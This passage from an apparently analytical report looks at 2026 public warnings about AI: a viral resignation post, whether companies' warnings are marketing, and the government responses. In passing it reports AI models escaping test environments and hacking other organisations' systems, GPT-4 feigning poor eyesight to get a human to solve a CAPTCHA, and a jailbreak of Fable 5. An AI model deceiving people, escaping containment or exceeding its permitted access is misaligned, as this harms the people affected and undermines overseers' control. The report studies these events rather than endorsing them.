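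Eleven headlines are far too few to settle this, and they aren't a random sample. A proper content analysis would cover every article about the three texts in a fixed set of outlets. Two people would independently record which remedy, if any, appears in the headline, in the first paragraph and in the rest of the article. If remedies appear in the body but not in the headline, editors are probably dropping them, but if they are missing throughout, reporters may never have noticed them.

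### Why one resignation passed 100 million views

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million.

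Coxon's post spread further than Sharma's, but view counts exaggerate the gap. The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts how often it shows a post, including repeat showings to one person. Readers reposted Coxon's post 164,000 times, about once per 1,000 views, while Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or one per 200 views. Repost rates usually fall once a post travels beyond its author's followers, so the lower rate does not show that Coxon was less persuasive. It suggests that his post spread more because X and a few large accounts showed it to a huge number of people than because each reader was especially keen to share it.

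The wording of these messages was quite different, although Lichtenberg and paddo both treat the message as more or less the same each time. Leike complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma's best-known line did not name AI. Coxon told readers that two named companies were gambling with the readers' own lives. The simplest explanation, that he wrote a more frightening and more personal sentence, therefore remains possible.

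Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is anger over data centres. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to them. That opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. By September the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to restrict new data centres. People who already resented AI for their electricity bills may have welcomed another reason to resent it. Semafor (2026) observed that most of the backlash after Coxon's resignation combined several issues, including hacking and the environmental harm from data centres.

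Another possibility is that the summer's break-ins had prepared people to listen. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the Hugging Face incident and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics made people more receptive than they had been to earlier warnings, and that Coxon's warning happened to come next. This fits the Engagious groups' reaction to the break-in, but most participants first heard of it from the researchers, only weeks before Coxon resigned. The incident had probably primed journalists, politicians and people who follow AI on X much more than the general public.

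According to paddo, the decisive factor was that insiders confirmed the claim, whereas they had met earlier resignations with silence. The timing fits, because Stanciuc was reporting Hubinger's reply before one in the morning in California, a few hours after Coxon's first post. Hubinger also had more to lose than an outsider, since he still worked for the company he was describing. But insiders were not completely silent in 2024. Altman replied to Leike's post that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That is a much weaker admission than a 10 per cent chance of extinction, so the content of an endorsement may matter more than the fact that an insider gave one.

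Spence's account of why sacrifices convince implies that Coxon's lost equity should have made his warning more credible. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested. That detail seems to have come out too late to explain why his post spread. According to Harding, the post already had 86 million views the morning after he published it, about half its total four days later. Amodei's agreement also came too late to have caused that first surge. What was known about Coxon's career might even have counted against him, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months.

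The table compares the two earlier resignations and the staff statement with Coxon's post.

| Warning | Majority against data centres | Recent break-ins by AI agents | Support from current staff | Speaks of people dying | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | No | No | Some | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Just forming | No | Little | Not directly | About 1 million |
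| Staff statement, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | More than 1,100 signed | No | No comparable count |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes | 169 million |

The staff statement is the most useful comparison. Chief scientists and company founders signed it, and it appeared a week after the break-in, when data centres were already unpopular. It made news, but Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that had far less effect than Coxon's. So unpopular data centres, recent incidents and insider support were probably not enough, even together. Coxon also said plainly that people could die, and was a single person with a story. One comparison is not enough to establish which of these differences mattered, and a short post was always going to spread more easily on X than a web page with a list of names.

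Luck may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades can start from small advantages, such as the early publicity Coxon received. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, anyone who leaves with a message can arrange such publicity, and it has no bearing on whether the message is true.

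The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed in 2006 how much such early advantages can affect success. About 14,000 people visited a website to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others were split into eight groups and saw how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. In those groups the hits were bigger, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any result was possible for the rest. If September 2026 could be repeated eight times, Coxon's post would probably do well each time, but it might reach 100 million views only once or twice.

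The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a *preference* cascade, in which people already hold a belief but keep quiet until they see that others share it. Coxon claimed that executives express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. If that is true, Hubinger's reply gave the public new information about what insiders think. The people who shared the post afterwards added no new information, so its popularity is not further evidence that he is right.

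The attention also did not visibly change the share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too fast. Readers can agree with a frightening post and change nothing, especially if they already thought AI was moving too fast.

### A warning that told people to start using AI

In February 2026, the month Sharma resigned, another warning on X drew tens of millions of views. It was an essay called *Something Big Is Happening* by Matt Shumer, who ran a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had heard of a new virus but few had changed their plans. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, and that other office workers would soon have the same experience.

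Shumer told individuals to prepare and did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. He advised readers to pay for the best available models, spend an hour a day trying them on real work and put some money aside. Anthropic's advice in April was for organisations that had to repair software, but anyone with a computer and about $20 a month could follow Shumer's the same evening. On Witte's account, advice this easy to follow should make people more likely to act and less likely to dismiss the threat.

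Shumer's essay also weakens some of the explanations for Coxon's success. It reached an enormous audience before data centres had become an established grievance and before the break-ins, and Shumer did not resign or give anything up. He wrote about jobs, which had topped Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of messages a few months earlier. Sharma wrote for the same platform at almost the same time and reached a small fraction of the audience, so public opinion that month cannot explain the difference.

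The essay was easy to read as a sales pitch because Shumer advised people to respond to a powerful product by buying it. Critics also recalled that in 2024 he had announced a model whose test scores outsiders could not reproduce. Whatever his motives, this kind of advice works against a slowdown. Readers who follow it may be better prepared, but their new subscriptions help pay for faster development, and workers who have come to depend on AI have less reason to support limits on it.

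It is unclear how many people took the advice. OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether subscriptions jumped in the days after the essay, but both had released new models the week before, and many customers would have signed up for those anyway.

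## Whether the warnings are marketing: what company conduct shows

Critics who call AI warnings marketing disagree about whom the companies want to win over, which could be customers, investors, lawmakers or the worried public. A warning that impresses investors may put off customers. The companies' conduct can help settle whether the warnings are marketing, because some actions make sense only for a company that believes its own warning.

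### Danger as an advertisement for power

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that people who hear that AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can also deal with their emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, adds that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and need to believe they are paying for something extraordinary. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks Coxon's and Amodei's warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real.

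Some of the best evidence for the charge that the warnings are marketing comes from GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's 2023 description of the model's training and safety problems. According to the card, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, which made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. The omission may have been careless, but it is what one would expect from a company advertising its product's power.

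The companies' paid advertising suggests that their warnings are not marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. If the companies thought danger attracted ordinary customers, they would presumably mention it there. According to *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), airlines learned that voicing a fear about your own product is worse than saying nothing. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI companies had been "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI even before Anthropic's staff spoke out. Companies trying to win the public back would be unlikely to frighten people further.

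Banks and investors may react differently, and some banks did want access to Mythos. But if warnings reliably sold models, we would expect other developers to issue them too. Meta and Mistral competed with OpenAI and Anthropic for years without making catastrophe a theme of their publicity. This is only moderate evidence, because both let anyone download many of their models, and a warning would have led people to ask why they did so. Companies in general say little about AI's dangers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of the world's 1,000 largest companies, estimates that 62 per cent do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Information companies acknowledged AI risk the most, which fits Serazio's argument, but the reason may be that they know the technology best.

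### Dependence and trust

The philosopher Shannon Vallor suspects that the warnings benefit companies in another way. She argues that when companies describe AI as almost supernaturally dangerous, people feel powerless and look to those same companies for protection. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists a similar effect among the ways that talk of extinction helps technology companies, and sums up their message to regulators as "only we can help you". Anthropic's conduct gives this charge some support. In April 2026 it offered Mythos as the remedy for the danger that models like Mythos posed. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in October the company presented its share offering as a step towards reducing AI's risks.

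If the companies want the public to depend on them, they have had little success. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
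| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The margin of error was 0.6 points, too small for chance to explain why AI companies came last. YouGov collected the answers in November and December 2025, before the warnings of 2026, but there is no sign that trust recovered afterwards. In 2026, Gallup found that Americans were less likely than in earlier years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Britain, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov found that 64 per cent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, while only 24 per cent favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

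People can distrust a company and still believe its warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from September 2026. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26 per cent thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying", but these respondents' fears, like those of Quinnipiac's respondents, may have come from sources other than AI leaders. People may also believe a company's warnings and still want someone independent to decide whether its technology is safe to use.

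Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent of Anthropic's respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth. Fewer chose independent watchdogs (29 per cent) or slower development (27 per cent). People who used AI every day at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did, but 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71 per cent of the public. Anthropic seems candid in publishing a result that is unflattering to its industry. It also used the announcement to promote its proposals for regulation, which the results support.

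### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a June 2026 report by the news agency AFP. The economics are plausible. If safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

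OpenAI's record in Europe supports the related suspicion that companies ask for rules in general but resist the ones that would bind them. *Time* reported that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to soften parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. The lobbying doesn't settle whether OpenAI was sincere, because a company that wanted regulation might also object to rules it considered badly drafted.

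Anthropic's proposals in 2026 fit the charge less well. It asked for mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models and for government power to block or recall dangerous ones. These rules would apply to Anthropic immediately and could stop it from selling its main product. A company that only wanted to hold back smaller competitors could have asked for something less risky for itself. Still, recall powers would be hardest on companies that let people download their models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Anthropic doesn't release its leading models that way, so it could sincerely want the rule and also gain from it.

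The accusers have interests of their own. LeCun spent years leading AI research at Meta, which released models for free. Jensen Huang, who said Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, runs Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei vehemently denied Huang's account of his motives, but an insincere executive would have denied it too, so the denial doesn't show that he is sincere.

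### The share sale

In June 2026 Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, told AFP that talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The timing fits his view, since OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in early June that they had filed preliminary applications to list their shares. On 4 June Anthropic proposed a global system for pausing AI development. The following Monday OpenAI predicted that by March 2028 AI could design and train its successors with little human help, and suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary".

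These proposals also committed the companies to very little. Anthropic would pause only if no competitor took advantage, and AFP reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. At the time, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The two companies issued major warnings or disclosures in April, June, July and September, so almost any filing date that spring or summer would have fallen within about a month of one. OpenAI had also been calling for an international authority since 2023. Amodei published his most optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors. Critics can call that essay a sales pitch too, but if they count both alarm and optimism as fundraising, timing can't show whether the warnings are marketing.

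Anthropic's public filing of 26 October is a better test, because the company wrote it for investors. Its risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic had legal reasons to include this warning, even though it looks like an advertisement for the technology's power. US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and shareholders are much likelier to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one that never materialised. A company might therefore include extinction on its lawyers' advice even if it thought the idea was nonsense.

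Many firms that do not develop AI also warn about its risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of US annual reports, found that 43 per cent of companies described AI as a risk, while only 23 per cent described it as part of their main business.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If warnings of danger helped sell shares, one would expect the filing to emphasise them.

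His reading is also awkward for Anthropic. The filing's core business plan is AI that improves itself. Amodei wants legal limits on how fast that process moves, but Anthropic says it will not slow down alone. Even so, the offering raised about $81 billion in November, the most on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

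Part of Marcus's charge could still be true. He thought the talk of a slowdown was meant to calm a public backlash. The talk could have done that and so helped the sale, even if investors didn't care about extinction.

### Changing the subject

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, an article in Scientific American urged the public and regulators not to "fall for this maneuver" and to look at the harm AI was already doing. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the same complaint in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. She argues that the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance, hacking incidents and military AI that already helps to kill people. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, likewise says the real danger is in the present.

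Hacking is a poor example for the charge that AI companies' extinction warnings distract from present harms, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins themselves and Amodei based his September warning on one of them. The charge is more plausible for surveillance and war, which seldom appear in those warnings. Even so, Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable sign in their experiments that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

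*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also doubts that talk of extinction gives executives their influence over policy. It argues that they already had money and power, and that the prospect of extinction strengthens the case for regulating them. This is a good reply to the claim that warnings protect companies from rules, but an executive could still prefer discussing future risks to discussing a recent military contract.

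### Costly actions

On Spence's account, we can test these charges by looking for actions that would hurt a cynical company more than a sincere one. A company's words can't settle any of the charges.

The oldest evidence for sincerity is that some executives were worried before they had AI products to sell. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not yet exist, so he cannot have written this to promote its products or a share sale eleven years later. But he soon benefited from the fear, because OpenAI recruited researchers and donors by promising to develop AI safely. He may also have changed his mind about the danger since then.

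*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar argument about Elon Musk. Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of exploiting fear of AI, and the survey concludes that the accusation "falls flat". That conclusion is too strong. The gift suggests that Musk was worried at the time, but he was already very rich, and his gift is not evidence of other executives' motives in 2026.

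By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up roughly two months of wider sales before it released a similar model to the public. A cynical company might have done the same if the model was unfinished, if it lacked the computing power to serve millions of customers, or if it wanted to build up demand. Outsiders could tell sincere caution from these other explanations if Anthropic revealed how much spare computing capacity it had in April, because turning away paying customers when it had capacity to serve them would be strong evidence of sincerity.

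OpenAI's pause is harder to explain as publicity, because it held up the company's own research. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If OpenAI was still releasing models every four to six weeks, the pause took up between a quarter and two-fifths of the usual time between releases. But a firm that feared only lawsuits or bad headlines might also stop work after an accident. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during the pause, and its spokesperson cited the pause when the Associated Press asked about the company's motives. A pause that began before any incident, or lasted while rivals pulled ahead, would be stronger evidence that the company's warnings are sincere.

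Staff who gave up money provide stronger evidence of sincerity, though mainly of their own. Coxon left before his stock options vested. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI let him keep the shares, but only after he had made his decision. Someone who thought the danger was invented would have had little reason to take that risk. OpenAI's attempt to keep departing staff quiet is also hard to reconcile with the idea that its employees' alarming statements were part of its marketing.

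Scientists with no stake in the companies can't show whether executives are sincere, but they are better placed to judge whether the danger is real, and they disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio shares his fears. Three Spanish academics took a different view in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Ramón López de Mántaras saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility in the warnings. Senén Barro found no basis for claiming that existential risk was close, but he was worried about cybersecurity and weak regulation. Nuria Oliver considered today's systems already dangerous because they can behave unpredictably. The three academics' doubts concern extinction much more than cyberattacks, so those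 doubts are not a reason to dismiss a warning like the one about Mythos.

### Disclosures that make motive matter less

A company's sincerity doesn't settle whether it is right about its model, and a company can both believe a warning and profit from it. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, urges people to study AI itself instead of executives' schemes, since motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. That is correct, but when outsiders have only the company's word, as they often do, they have to consider why it might be exaggerating. Independent evidence would help them, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed.

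The invented one-sentence warning about hospital networks gives readers almost nothing to check. The company could have written this instead:

> In 12 of 40 attempts, our model took control of a copy of a 300-bed hospital's network in under an hour. A researcher gave it one employee's password, and nobody was defending the network. Our previous model succeeded once, and the best downloadable model never did. We expect a downloadable model to match this result by June 2027.

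Readers now know how often the attack failed and how much help the model had. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA left out this kind of information. Readers can also see that the ability is new, and they can check the forecast in June 2027, whatever the company hoped to gain from it.

An outside laboratory should repeat the test, and the company should reveal who chose and paid the laboratory and whether the company could have blocked publication. The company can confidentially give the laboratory any details that would help attackers. Part of this is already under way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates some companies' models, OpenAI has called for independent auditors if the government won't regulate, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company stands by its promise to admit outside evaluators. Legal filings are no substitute for outside testing,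 because companies have to disclose risks that affect their investors, which may not include dangers to everyone else.

Companies could also commit to running the same tests on every new model and publishing all the results, including the failures. A company that did so could no longer issue warnings only when they served its interests, and readers could see whether its warnings tracked the test results or its fundraising.

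## How governments responded

Most official responses to the 2026 warnings were preparations for cyberattacks. The United States went further in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Proposals to stop AI development did not get beyond bills and speeches. President Donald Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and three weeks later he announced a task force on AI.

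Bans fit a reading of a warning as a call to stop, conditions on training or release fit a call to slow down, and spending on defences fits a call to prepare. Some measures fit more than one of these readings. Officials can also dismiss a warning as a sales pitch or as untrue.

### The June order

Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight in January 2025 but did not issue a full order of his own until 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly tells agencies to prepare. It gives them 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian computer systems, and also requires them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would bring companies and government together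 to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Another part of the order sets up a voluntary scheme for access before release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

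The order names no company, incident or warning. It refers only to "new national security considerations", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is no more specific. By contrast, King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* connects the order with increased attention to what new models can do in cyberattacks, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) calls the arrival of such models the catalyst.

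The order's contents support the same conclusion. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the order gives trusted defenders early access so that they can repair flaws before a model spreads. It doesn't mention extinction or AI escaping human control. But the idea of early government access predates the order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the scheme closely resembles the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked.

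Trump had called off an earlier signing on 21 May because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The draft had given the government 90 days of access, and the revised order gave it 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the cut a minor win for the technology industry and its advocates, such as David Sacks. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that little else changed. Opponents had apparently shortened the access period but failed to stop the order.

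### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the requirement the most significant step the government had taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

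Accounts differ on why the government issued the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said researchers at Amazon had found it, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

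A fourth possibility is hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

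None of the four explanations involves a public warning by a developer, but Anthropic's earlier warning may still have made the order easier to defend. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers much of the order's legal reasoning unprecedented. For example, the Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence services. Anthropic had done more than anyone to publicise what its Mythos models could do.

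In June the company had to argue that the danger was small. It wrote that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which rival models could also find. This is compatible with its claims in April, because a jailbreak may unlock only a fraction of what a model can do, but an official who remembered those claims could reasonably have hesitated. The episode also made it riskier to issue a warning, since a company that advertises a model's dangerous ability may now lose the right to sell the model.

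The department exempted some trusted American organisations from the controls on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak, but reserved the right to reimpose them. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

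The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in name only. It reports that officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

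By then, American policy was closer to the slow reading than it appears from the June order. But the government controlled only who got a model first, and neither the order nor the June letter limited how fast a company could train the next one.

### Congress and the Pentagon reply to Coxon

Members of Congress responded within a day to Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Lichtenberg notes that none of the earlier resignations and staff statements had drawn such a quick response from both parties.

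Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had been one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, Axios reported. This was at least a change of emphasis, though he seems not to have endorsed a particular measure.

Others used the occasion to promote measures they already supported. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, promised a bill to pause AI development and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a "kill switch". Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish oversight of advanced models, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

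Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place, although its name suggests a permanent stop. The proposal is close to what Coxon had suggested.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's warning, describing it as a well-written tweet that brought together existing fears. He said it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms. But the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic at the time, and Michael announced on the same occasion that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company.

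Sacks, who chairs a presidential advisory council and regards such alarm as manufactured, demanded that Anthropic's share sale be delayed until the claims had been investigated. His proposal would have punished the company whose employee had spoken out without restricting anyone else's AI development.

### Trump's changing tone

Trump's first reaction to the summer's break-ins was fairly mild. On 29 July, a reporter asked him about the OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment. Hugging Face had just counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models over five days. Trump replied, "We're looking at controls," but added that he didn't want restrictions that would put America second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

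On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump published a series of angry posts. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes the posts as a reply to Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all asked for more government oversight. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, adds that Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

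Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. On Spence's account, a request that could ruin the companies making it should make their warnings more credible, but Trump inferred a conspiracy instead. Basu (2026) explains in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the investigation into his links with Russia and saw them as an attack on his legacy. If so, better wording would hardly have helped, because he had already decided what kind of people issue such warnings.

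Even in these posts Trump took credit for a safeguard, writing that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. At the end of September he met the heads of the largest AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary agreement to, in effect, police themselves. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members included Emil Michael. Its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead and to protect and improve Americans' lives, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump did not present it as a response to any warning.

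In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

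His tone changed more than his policy did. His remark about guardrails is almost what he had said in July, so his September comments look like an outburst rather than a change of position. From May to November he accepted arrangements that he could describe as voluntary and objected to anything that might make America lose its lead. The main exception is the June export controls, which his administration imposed on a single company and soon lifted.

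### The bill that Anthropic wrote

In October Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the outside evaluators who test models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

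The June withdrawal helps explain the court requirement. Anthropic complained at the time that officials gave it only verbal evidence, and it asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Under Anthropic's own bill, a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws would almost certainly not have been enough to take Fable 5 off the market.

The critics' objection is strongest on the word "imminent". Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. A judge could reasonably find that a danger six months away is not imminent. The government then could not act on the company's own warning until it was nearly too late. Much would depend on how the final text defined the term.

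The value of an outside test depends on the tester's competence and independence, yet the bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence. A defender could argue with some force that a court would protect companies from officials who dislike them, which was a real concern after June, and that a modest bill is more likely to pass. But neither point explains why evaluators should need no licence.

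Anthropic had publicly asked for mandatory testing and a power to block or recall dangerous models. The leaked text of the bill kept a blocking power but made it hard to use, as one would expect from a company that wants regulation but also wants to limit what regulation can do to it. Lawmakers who take a company's warning seriously still have to judge its proposed remedy separately.

### Slowing down as surrender

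The main argument in Washington against a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The argument predates the warnings of 2026. Trump used it in late 2025 against separate state AI laws, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had warned bank executives about Mythos in April, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website.

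This framing makes a proposal to develop AI more carefully look like a proposal to lose, and makes the person proposing it look naive or disloyal. Trump went as far as using the words "Treasonists" and "Traitors".

The argument still deserves an answer. Its strong point is that American companies lose a month of their lead for every month they delay while Chinese companies continue at full speed. Suppose the Americans are four months ahead and agree to spend two years on work that would have taken one. After two years they have made one year's progress and the Chinese have made two, so the Americans are eight months behind.

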